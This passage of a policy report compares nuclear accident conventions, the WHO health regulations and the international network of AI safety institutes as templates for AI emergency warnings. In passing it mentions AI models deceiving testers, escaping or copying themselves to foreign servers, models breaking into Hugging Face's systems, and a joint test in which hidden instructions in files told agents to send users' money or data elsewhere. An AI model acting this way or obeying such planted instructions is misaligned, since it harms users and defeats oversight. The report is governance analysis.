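| 04:30 | Workers seal the containment and stop the first release |
| 04:49 | The IAEA receives Romania's first notice |
| 06:31 | The IAEA publishes the notice on its protected website |

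Other countries' players therefore saw the notice on the website three and a half hours after the accident began, when the first release was already over. They did not learn from the website that the release had stopped until 08:15. Some countries may have heard earlier, because the agency also used fax. Moldova received a direct warning from Romania 27 minutes before the IAEA's. The agency was slowest in the first hours, when speed mattered most. By the evening, it was publishing new messages within about six minutes.

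Many of the other failures were mundane. A UN environmental emergency unit never activated its response because its registry forwarded ten faxes to a single person, who was away. A Hungarian duty officer received three copies of each message and was overwhelmed by forwarding them. In Moldova, weak English slowed decisions. Romania found that its decision makers' responsibilities were not clearly defined. Yet most participants graded their performance as satisfactory or excellent. They appointed their own evaluators, so the specific failures are better evidence of performance than the grades.

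Romania hosted the exercise again in June 2025, with more than 75 countries and ten international organisations taking part. The 36-hour simulation added cyber threats and a social media simulator, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Teams from seven countries practised measuring radiation from the air and on the ground. After an earlier dirty bomb exercise, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reported that safety and security authorities needed to work together better. They would face the same difficulty in an AI emergency that might be an accident or an attack.

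### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people had to flee nearby towns. Japanese authorities were in contact with the IAEA that day, so foreign governments did not have to work out from air samples that an accident had happened.

Getting good information afterwards was harder. Within days, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly pressed Japan for more timely and detailed reports and flew to Tokyo to improve communication. Japan first rated the accident at level 4, then raised the rating to level 5 a week after the earthquake and to level 7 a month after it. The convention requires a state to share only the information it has, and many of the plant's instruments had lost power. At first, the IAEA mostly relayed Japan's reports. Later that year, member states asked it to provide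 its own analysis of accidents and how they might develop.

### Minimum duties without penalties

The 1986 conventions apply once something has gone wrong. In 1994, governments added a treaty on prevention, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. It requires each state with nuclear power plants to license them, keep a regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear energy, and test its emergency plans. The preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant.

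About every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets these duties. The other parties send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the reports in Vienna. Each group agrees by consensus on a review that lists good practices, challenges and suggestions. A state that does badly faces no fines or trade sanctions.

Participation is uneven. At the review in April 2026, 87 of the 98 parties attended, 13 had filed no report and another 11 had filed late, including China. A third of the parties asked no written questions. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem that limits the value of the reviews. But none of the 13 parties that filed no report has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than they might seem to. States with plants do face scrutiny. France received more than 240 questions, according to its regulator,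 ASNR. Of the 5,481 questions submitted, only 79 went unanswered.

Peer review also does little to help a state that wants to comply but can't. One party told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its duties because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict.

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to make the convention stricter by amending the article on how plants are designed and built. The stronger safeguards would also have affected older plants. Two thirds of the parties voted to send the proposal to a special conference in February 2015. Russia and the US opposed it, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Opponents argued that an amendment would stall in national parliaments. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the opposition mainly political because some countries could hardly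 have ratified a changed treaty. Many also feared the cost of refitting old plants, he said in a statement quoted by Reuters.

The conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which endorsed its main ideas as a political commitment. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Wanner also called this outcome a success for Switzerland. That is fair as far as the principles go, but no state took on a new legal duty. The parties reaffirmed the declaration at the 2026 review. States may likewise fail to tighten a weak AI treaty, even after an accident has shown the need.

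### How well the comparison fits AI

The case for copying the 1986 conventions is that they are useful even though they require little of states. States could join without agreeing on whether nuclear power was a good idea, opening their plants to inspectors or accepting penalties. The US and the Soviet Union both signed during the Cold War. An AI agreement could adopt the round-the-clock contact points, the two-stage notice and the exercises with few changes. It could also settle in advance who directs foreign experts and who pays them.

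Critics of the comparison first object that AI incidents may be harder to detect from abroad. The Soviet Union admitted the accident after its neighbours had measured the radiation and, within hours, traced it to the right part of the world. If an AI model deceives its testers or escapes briefly inside a company's network, the developer may be the only one who can see it. A duty to report would then depend on the honesty of the company and its government, and other countries would have little chance of catching a lie.

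This objection is strong for failures inside a laboratory but weaker once a model affects outsiders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could look for traces of the intrusion. Still, such traces may not show which model was responsible or whether a human was directing it. For an equivalent of Sweden's air filters, governments would need their own means of detection, such as access to cloud providers' records.

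The other common objection is that nuclear plants are few and fixed, while software can be anywhere. Only 37 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety have plants that are operating, under construction or permanently shut down. Frontier training also depends on a few large sites, so the comparison with nuclear plants works better for registering and supervising developers than for tracking copies of a published or stolen model.

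An AI convention would also need a different trigger for notification. A release of radiation that crosses a border is unusual and tends to be serious, but a popular AI model is already used in most countries, so almost any fault in it crosses borders. States would receive too many notices if every such fault had to be reported. Limiting reports to harm abroad would leave out cases where a model escaped and the developer contained it in time. The convention would therefore have to define which near misses are serious enough to report, which the 1986 drafters left to each state's discretion.

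An AI emergency could also leave less time to respond. Chernobyl's cloud took about a day to reach Sweden, so even the three and a half hours of the 2005 exercise would have left time to prepare. A model could copy itself to foreign servers before any official had read the notice. The most useful help might then be an order to shut down computers in another country, and under the 1986 terms that country's government would be free to refuse.

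## The International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives governments a written test for judging whether a disease outbreak is serious enough to report. The test is part of the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. The 1986 nuclear conventions, by contrast, largely left each state to judge when an accident was serious enough to report.

The present regulations date from 2005. The previous version required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new lung disease, later called SARS, when it appeared in the country's south in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to WHO the following February. WHO's members then rewrote the regulations to cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its source. The regulations would already cover an outbreak that somebody started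 with an AI model's help, although they require states to report the disease rather than the model.

The regulations took effect on 15 June 2007 and had 197 parties by December 2025. WHO's member states adopt them at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly. Unusually, the regulations then bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas nuclear conventions bind only the states that ratify them. No international body can bind its members to rules on AI in a way similar to WHO's.

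### From a hospital to Geneva

Each state names a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Britain's is a team at the UK Health Security Agency. Under the British protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), no other body should write to WHO on these matters, and the health ministry must approve each notification before the team sends it.

Officials decide what to report by using Annex 2 of the regulations. Four diseases go to WHO every time, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. A longer list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, always requires an assessment. So does any other event of possible international concern, even when nobody knows the cause. PAHO's *Risk assessment*, from WHO's office for the Americas, gives the four questions that officials must then ask:

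1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. In the flow chart reproduced by Bahrain's Ministry of Health, officials who answer yes to fewer than two do not notify WHO at that point and reassess when they know more. The questions set no numerical thresholds, so officials can apply them to a disease nobody has seen before, but two honest officials can answer them differently.

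The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO starts only once a state has completed its assessment. The regulations separately require states to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which would make three days in total. But a government can delay notification by delaying its assessment.

WHO can follow up press reports, rumours or a tip from another country without waiting for the government concerned to notify it. It can ask that government to verify the information, and the government then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about infected people or contaminated goods that have crossed a border.

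WHO generally has to keep a state's notification from other governments until it has confirmed international spread, declared an emergency, or found that control measures are likely to fail or need to begin abroad at once. By contrast, the IAEA must pass on a notice it receives under the nuclear convention. Confidentiality may make a government more willing to report early, but it delays the warning to neighbouring countries.

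WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general first consults the affected state, but if the two still disagree after 48 hours, the process goes ahead. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general. The affected state can present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. After declaring an emergency, the director-general recommends measures to governments, such as screening travellers. Under the regulations, these recommendations are non-binding and expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

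### The Wuhan outbreak

On 30 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The next day they published a statement on their website, where WHO's office in China found it. The table applies Annex 2 to the statement's contents.

| Question | Evidence on 31 December 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 people had pneumonia, seven of them severely | Probably yes |
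| Unusual or unexpected? | The cause was unknown, and many patients had links to one seafood market | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Wuhan had an international airport, but officials reported no clear spread between people | Unclear |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | No country had imposed any, though a suspected return of SARS might prompt them | Unclear |

Two yes answers make an event notifiable, so the outbreak was notifiable on this evidence, even without proof that the disease was contagious. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the regulations allow, and by then they knew of 44 cases.

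The list of four diseases, which includes SARS, nearly applied as well. On 30 December, a laboratory told a Wuhan hospital that one patient's sample contained the SARS virus, but it was a close relative that nobody had identified before. A confirmed case of SARS would have obliged China to notify WHO without asking any of the four questions. Because the virus was new, officials had room for judgement.

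More delays followed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and on 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the virus spread between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, by which time the virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

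An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO in 2021 judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January 2020. It also called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen instead of acting on the declaration. WHO had heard about the outbreak within a day or so of the first official alarm in Wuhan. Getting full information out of China and persuading other governments to act took longer.

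Some governments wanted WHO to be able to issue a lower-level alert before declaring a full emergency. But a review committee concluded in 2021 that this would not fix countries' failure to act on WHO's advice, according to Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies* (2021).

### Building the capacity to respond

A state can report an outbreak only if its doctors and laboratories have detected it. The regulations therefore require every party to build "core capacities", which are the nearest existing equivalent of the Venice statement's minimum measures. Local health workers must be able to spot unusual illness and report it immediately. Regional officials must be able to confirm the report, and the national government must be able to test samples, send specialists, run an emergency plan and contact hospitals, airports and ports at any hour.

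States had five years, until June 2012, to develop the minimum capacities the regulations require. They could obtain a two-year extension by showing a need and a plan, and in exceptional cases another two years. In November 2014, more than two years after the original deadline, a WHO review committee counted 64 states, about a third of the total, that said they had the minimum capacities. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended.

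States also assessed their own capacities. The weakness of self-assessment mattered in 2014, when Ebola spread for months in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone before WHO declared an emergency. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. In 2016, WHO and its partners introduced the joint external evaluation, in which a team of foreign experts visits a country, usually for about a week, reviews its capacities with its officials and scores each one from 1 to 5. More than 100 countries had completed an evaluation before COVID-19, and some have since invited a team back. WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists a second evaluation of Zambia in October 2023.

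The evaluations are voluntary, so a government that expects a bad score can decline to be evaluated. A week is also too short to check every hospital, and the evaluators depend heavily on documents and interviews. They can confirm that a plan exists more easily than they can confirm that people would follow it.

### Did preparation help?

COVID-19 let researchers check the scores against a real emergency. Two American organisations and a British research firm had published the best-known ranking, the Global Health Security Index, in October 2019. It placed the US first and Britain second, and both went on to suffer very high death tolls.

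In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infections and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age. Neither the index nor the scores from WHO's evaluations had a meaningful association with these outcomes. Countries where people trusted one another and their government tended to have fewer infections. The researchers estimated that if trust was the cause, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people.

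Ledesma and colleagues disagreed in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, arguing that earlier comparisons had made well-prepared countries look worse than they were because these countries tend to have older populations and to count more of their deaths. When they adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as COVID-19, countries with higher index scores did better, although the US remained an outlier. Some members of the team worked for an organisation that helps produce the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the problem they identified is real, because a country that tests few people will seem to have had a mild epidemic.

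The studies measured different outcomes, so both results could be correct. Laboratories and intensive care beds may have saved lives without preventing many infections, which depended more on what people were willing to do. Neither study shows causation or supports the idea that a high score guarantees a good response. An AI safety authority might similarly have excellent testers and a detailed plan but still fail because its government ignored its warnings or the public did not believe them.

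### Why states report late

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive for the country that reports it. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa promptly announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later called Omicron. Within days, Britain, the EU and the US had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. This dilemma is explicit in Annex 2 of the regulations, which lists a risk of trade and travel restrictions among the reasons to report.

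The regulations offer little protection against such losses. Countries may go beyond WHO's advice if their measures are based on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. If they turn travellers or goods away, or delay them for more than 24 hours, they must give WHO their reasons. WHO can then ask them to reconsider, but it cannot overrule them.

The International Health Regulations contain no fines or sanctions for a government that hides an outbreak, and a dispute goes to binding arbitration only if both states have agreed to it. WHO's strongest response is to publicise what it knows. If a state refuses WHO's help with a serious risk, WHO "should" share its information with other countries, after taking the state's views into account. This threat is weak when the state holds most of the evidence, because WHO then has little to share.

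Governments resist partly because they do not want foreign officials to decide whether their hospitals are failing or their borders should close. Local officials may also fear their superiors and be slow to report bad news about a factory or a market, so the focal point in the capital may not hear about it in time.

Taiwan is not a member of WHO and has no seat at the World Health Assembly, although it emailed WHO on 31 December 2019 to ask about the pneumonia in Wuhan. An AI agreement run by a UN agency might well leave Taiwan out too, even though its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

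### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022, the US proposed a broad package of changes to the regulations, and other states followed with more than 300 submissions. Several states wanted the time limit to start earlier. According to a compilation by WHO (2023), India, New Zealand and the US proposed requiring a state to complete its assessment within 48 hours of its focal point receiving the relevant information. Russia and Malaysia supported similar wording. The Assembly left that deadline out of the text it adopted on 1 June 2024.

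The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a contagious disease that:

- has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- exceeds, or is likely to exceed, what their health systems can handle
- causes, or is likely to cause, substantial social or economic disruption
- needs rapid and fair international action, involving the whole of government and society

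States adopted a stronger term for a disaster already under way but rejected a proposal for an early action alert, below the existing level, that would have signalled a disaster that might still be avoided.

Each state must now also name a national authority to coordinate the regulations at home. The focal point had mainly been a channel for messages, and in many countries nobody had the job of getting ministries to work together. The amendments also added outbreak prevention to the core capacities. They require WHO to help poorer countries get access to vaccines and medicines, and they set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for those countries, but not the new fund they had asked for.

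The US and the EU wanted a stronger way to check compliance, but the amendments created a committee of all the parties, which must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. This arrangement resembles the peer review of nuclear safety, except that the amendments do not require parties to file national reports for the others to question.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states then party to the Regulations, and three more were due to follow a year later. The other 11 had rejected them. Seven of these, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said that they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. In 2022, states had cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten in order to speed up reform. As a result, several democracies had to reject changes they supported because their parliaments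 could not approve them in time.

### The American departure

The rejections by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the US seem to be political. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the American health department, claimed that the amendments would let WHO "order global lockdowns". Experts interviewed for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), a FactCheck.org article, called this "entirely untrue". The text of the regulations supports the experts, since it defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding. Ashley Dalton, a British health minister, made the same point in UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025) and added that nobody had proposed such a power during the negotiations.

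The US completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from political influence by its members. The US had already stopped funding WHO and withdrawn its staff. WHO contested whether the withdrawal was complete. It told Michigan Public (2026) that its other members would decide if and when the departure took effect, whether or not the US paid its outstanding dues.

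Leaving WHO does not automatically end a state's duties under the regulations. HHS warned that the amendments would bind the US despite its withdrawal unless it rejected them in time. On that reading, the US is still bound by the earlier version of the regulations, but it no longer funds WHO, which receives the notices.

American officials planned to exchange information through agreements with individual countries instead. In 1News' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026), Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, doubted that the US would reach more than a couple of dozen such agreements. He thought China, where many new viruses first appear, was unlikely to sign one. The US would be in a stronger position on AI because many of the leading developers are American and other countries would want its warnings. But it would still depend on those countries to report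 what American models did abroad.

### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, the Assembly also adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty. It relies on the regulations to determine when an emergency exists and deals mainly with preventing pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. Negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and to the benefits of studying them. States cannot sign the treaty until they have adopted this annex, and the treaty needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

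Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half as a donation. This exchange responds to an old grievance. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford.

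By September 2026, negotiators still disagreed about what a country must do after detecting a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that positions were converging and that some delegates saw no reason to rush, but one of the treaty's architects warned of the dangers of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states now aim to put the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, two years after the treaty's adoption (WHO, *Member States reiterate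 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

### What AI proposals borrow

The list of diseases that states must always report is attractive for AI because it removes the argument about whether harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) uses a similar list for events such as the theft of a model's weights. But loss of control has no equivalent to the laboratory test that confirms smallpox. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. A list also covers only events that someone foresaw, and the new coronavirus was not on WHO's. An AI agreement would therefore also need general questions for judging unlisted events, which would give governments room to hesitate.

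The proposed national contact points resemble WHO's focal points. The British example shows that states would have to decide whether the staff can send a warning before a minister approves it. A deadline that starts when a government finishes its assessment would also not prevent a developer from taking a week to report.

Capacity targets need someone to check them, and they can be hard to meet. Most states missed the first deadline for the health capacities, even though almost every country already had doctors, laboratories and a health ministry. Few countries have people who can test a frontier model, so it may make more sense to demand a great deal from the handful of states that host developers or large data centres, and only a contact point and a basic plan from the rest. A uniform standard is easier to defend for disease because an outbreak can begin in any country.

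Mengesha values the regulations for setting a deadline for warnings and giving every government the same information while the facts are still uncertain. He points out that health and nuclear officials built up trust over decades and learned from successive disasters. He doubts that AI governance can rely on learning this way, since the failures may be more severe and leave less time to respond.

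The Pandemic Agreement also suggests a way to reward reporting. A state that gave early warning of a dangerous model could receive priority access to security patches, defensive AI tools or foreign experts. Companies and governments would have to agree beforehand on what to provide and to whom, and negotiators have already spent more than a year on that question for vaccines.

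## The international network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union run a network of AI safety institutes. It is the closest thing in AI to the body of national authorities that the Venice signatories wanted. Its members test models together and compare methods, but they have not promised to warn one another of any danger.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, lists steps they might take together, including "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The list begins with "may include", so these steps are only suggestions.

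The network that followed had slightly different members from the group that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but were not among the founding members the US announced in September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kenya joined without having signed. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

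China is not a member. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called its absence notable because China had attended the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as "technical organisations" and gave them four areas of work:

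- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- testing, including joint tests and common best practices
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development

Each area is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and none includes the Seoul idea of monitoring incidents. The launch agenda did not cover emergencies either. Delegates discussed AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content.

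### How the members meet

The members have met about every six months, usually alongside a large AI conference. CSIS had recommended this interval before the launch.

| Date | Place | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Adopted the mission statement and released the first joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Published the third joint test and a research agenda on AI-generated content |
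| December 2025 | San Diego | Changed the network's name and discussed how to evaluate models |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Planned to compare test methods at the AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Completed the first best-practice document |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine of the network's ten members, all but Kenya, as attending the Vancouver meeting. CSIS described the original voting arrangement as consensus or opt-in by default, so a member can decline to join a project without breaking any rule. The UK's institute has coordinated the network since December 2025 and leads the drafting of its guidance. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American policy institute IAPS, raised the question of a secretariat early on. A secretariat would matter in an emergency because a national institute coordinating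 the network would also have to handle the crisis in its own country.

Joint tests are the network's most practical work. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a 2024 trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes.

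### Testing agents in nine languages

The network's third and largest test, in 2025, covered AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participating members, and the US is not among them.

Singapore led one half of the test, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the organisers took most of the tasks from public benchmarks. The agents used simulated tools that imitated actions such as sending money without carrying them out. Some requests were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. The rest were vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained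 a password.

The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including French and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language. A large closed model and a smaller open-weight model attempted each task once. Human annotators and two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

When humans scored the results, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best pass rates were about 99% in an earlier joint test, which covered conversation rather than action, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Only the larger model did better in English than in other languages.

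These pass rates measure more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools in one of the vague tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An incompetent agent could therefore score as low as a dangerous one, though a government would want to respond to them very differently.

The two judge models disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Some agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

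The UK led the other half of the test, which covered hacking. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same two benchmarks on the same two models, then varied settings such as the number of attempts. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI cautions that a limit set too low could hide what more capable models can do. The models also ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

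Any shared tripwire would depend on this kind of work, because two governments cannot act on the same warning sign if their laboratories get different results. But the joint tests are far too slow to provide the warning themselves. Seah and colleagues' full report came out six months after the summary. An institute working alone can move much faster. In April 2026, the British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

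### What they agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement about evaluations, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points cover practices that few scientists would object to. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should also check their results for errors, test in several languages, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow.

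An emergency agreement would depend more on answers to the questions the members had not settled. They had not agreed on whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. A tripwire needs a risk model, since without one there is no reason to act at one score rather than another. The members also had not agreed on what information evaluators should share, which tests to prioritize, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

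The first best-practice document followed in July. In it, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the group now calls itself, advises independent evaluators on automated tests of models. It explains how to choose a benchmark, keep scoring comparable and get a model to perform at its best. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the score was alarming. The mission statement had given interpretation as an example of the guidance the members would work on.

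UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers by three network members, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. Singapore's paper is about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but recommends withholding sensitive details, such as test material on weapons or hacking. The French institute advises evaluators with little time to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is also good advice for designing a tripwire, although the French paper is about scarce resources. The network's members plan to work on AI agents next.

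### Dropping "safety"

The new name dates from the San Diego meeting in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the network as a way to build trust in AI, which the government considers vital for people to adopt it.

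The American explanation is more openly national. The US institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the network.

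The trade press article *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the change as part of a trend. Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The less charitable reading, that governments were losing interest in safety, fits the wider politics described in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House report on AI crises. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write there that the EU has shifted from safety towards competitiveness, and that Britain has pursued American investment instead of the AI regulation its government had promised.

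The network's work changed less than its name, since the joint tests had been about measurement from the start. But the original mission statement referred to helping governments understand risks and to minimising harm, which a member could have cited to justify adding emergency work. That work would be harder to justify under "measurement, evaluation and science".

### If the phone rang on a Saturday night

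Nothing the network has published, from its mission statement to its account of the July 2026 Seoul meeting, mentions duty officers or a list of contacts who answer at any hour. If a developer in one member country told its national institute late on a Saturday that a model had copied itself to servers abroad, the institute would first need to reach its counterparts. The directors know one another and may well have exchanged phone numbers, but a deputy standing in for one of them could not rely on that.

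Staffing a desk around the clock would be a burden for the smaller institutes. In 2024, CSIS counted about 20 to 30 employees, mostly technical experts, at each of the more established ones. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at the desk takes more than four full-time staff, even before allowing for illness and holidays. An on-call phone would be cheaper and probably enough at first.

The institute would also be free to say nothing about an incident. The mission statement provides for sharing research and test results "as appropriate", and neither the February list nor the July guidance adds a duty to report incidents, so there is no trigger or deadline for reporting.

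If the institute wanted to share details, it would need a secure way to send them, and the network has not announced one. CSIS warned before the launch that some institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models, and in 2026 the members still listed what to share as an open question. Private arrangements could exist, but they would not help members that did not know about them.

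Finally, somebody would have to take the model off the servers. In CSIS's comparison of the members' functions, only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role. The other institutes could explain to their governments what the model was likely to do, but would depend on a regulator, a court or the police to remove it.

### Arrangements between pairs of countries

Some members have closer ties with each other than with the network. Before the network's launch, the US and Britain had agreed to cooperate through their institutes, and Britain had partnerships with Canada and France. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two governments will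 also work on compatible security standards.

The most useful item for an emergency is a promise to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US, whose members already exchange secrets. A British official could therefore send a worrying test result to Canadian officials through existing secure channels.

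The announcement gives no trigger or deadline for such a message, so each side still decides when to send one. The channel also excludes six of the network's ten members, because the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are not in the Five Eyes. Bilateral deals could give some countries an early warning while others learn of the problem from the news.

### Proposals for an emergency role

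People have suggested an emergency role for the network since its early days. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed common protocols for sharing data, evaluating systems jointly and communicating in an emergency, with some institutes specialising in incident response. The Paris Call, a November 2026 statement, also gives the network a role.

The most specific proposal responds to a scandal involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, users found that they could make Grok "undress" people in photographs, including children. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), published in the American law and security journal Just Security, describes how governments responded one by one. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, France raided the offices of the social network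 X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal.

Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of national institutes, including China's. Members would be bound to share data about any cross-border AI harm within 24 to 48 hours. Separately, large economies would sign notification agreements. If a regulator in one country identified a systemic harm, its counterparts in the other signatory countries would be legally required to respond as far as their own laws allowed, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. The existing international network of institutes would set up the notification system. According to Just Security, the agreements would need no new treaty body and could be in force within months.

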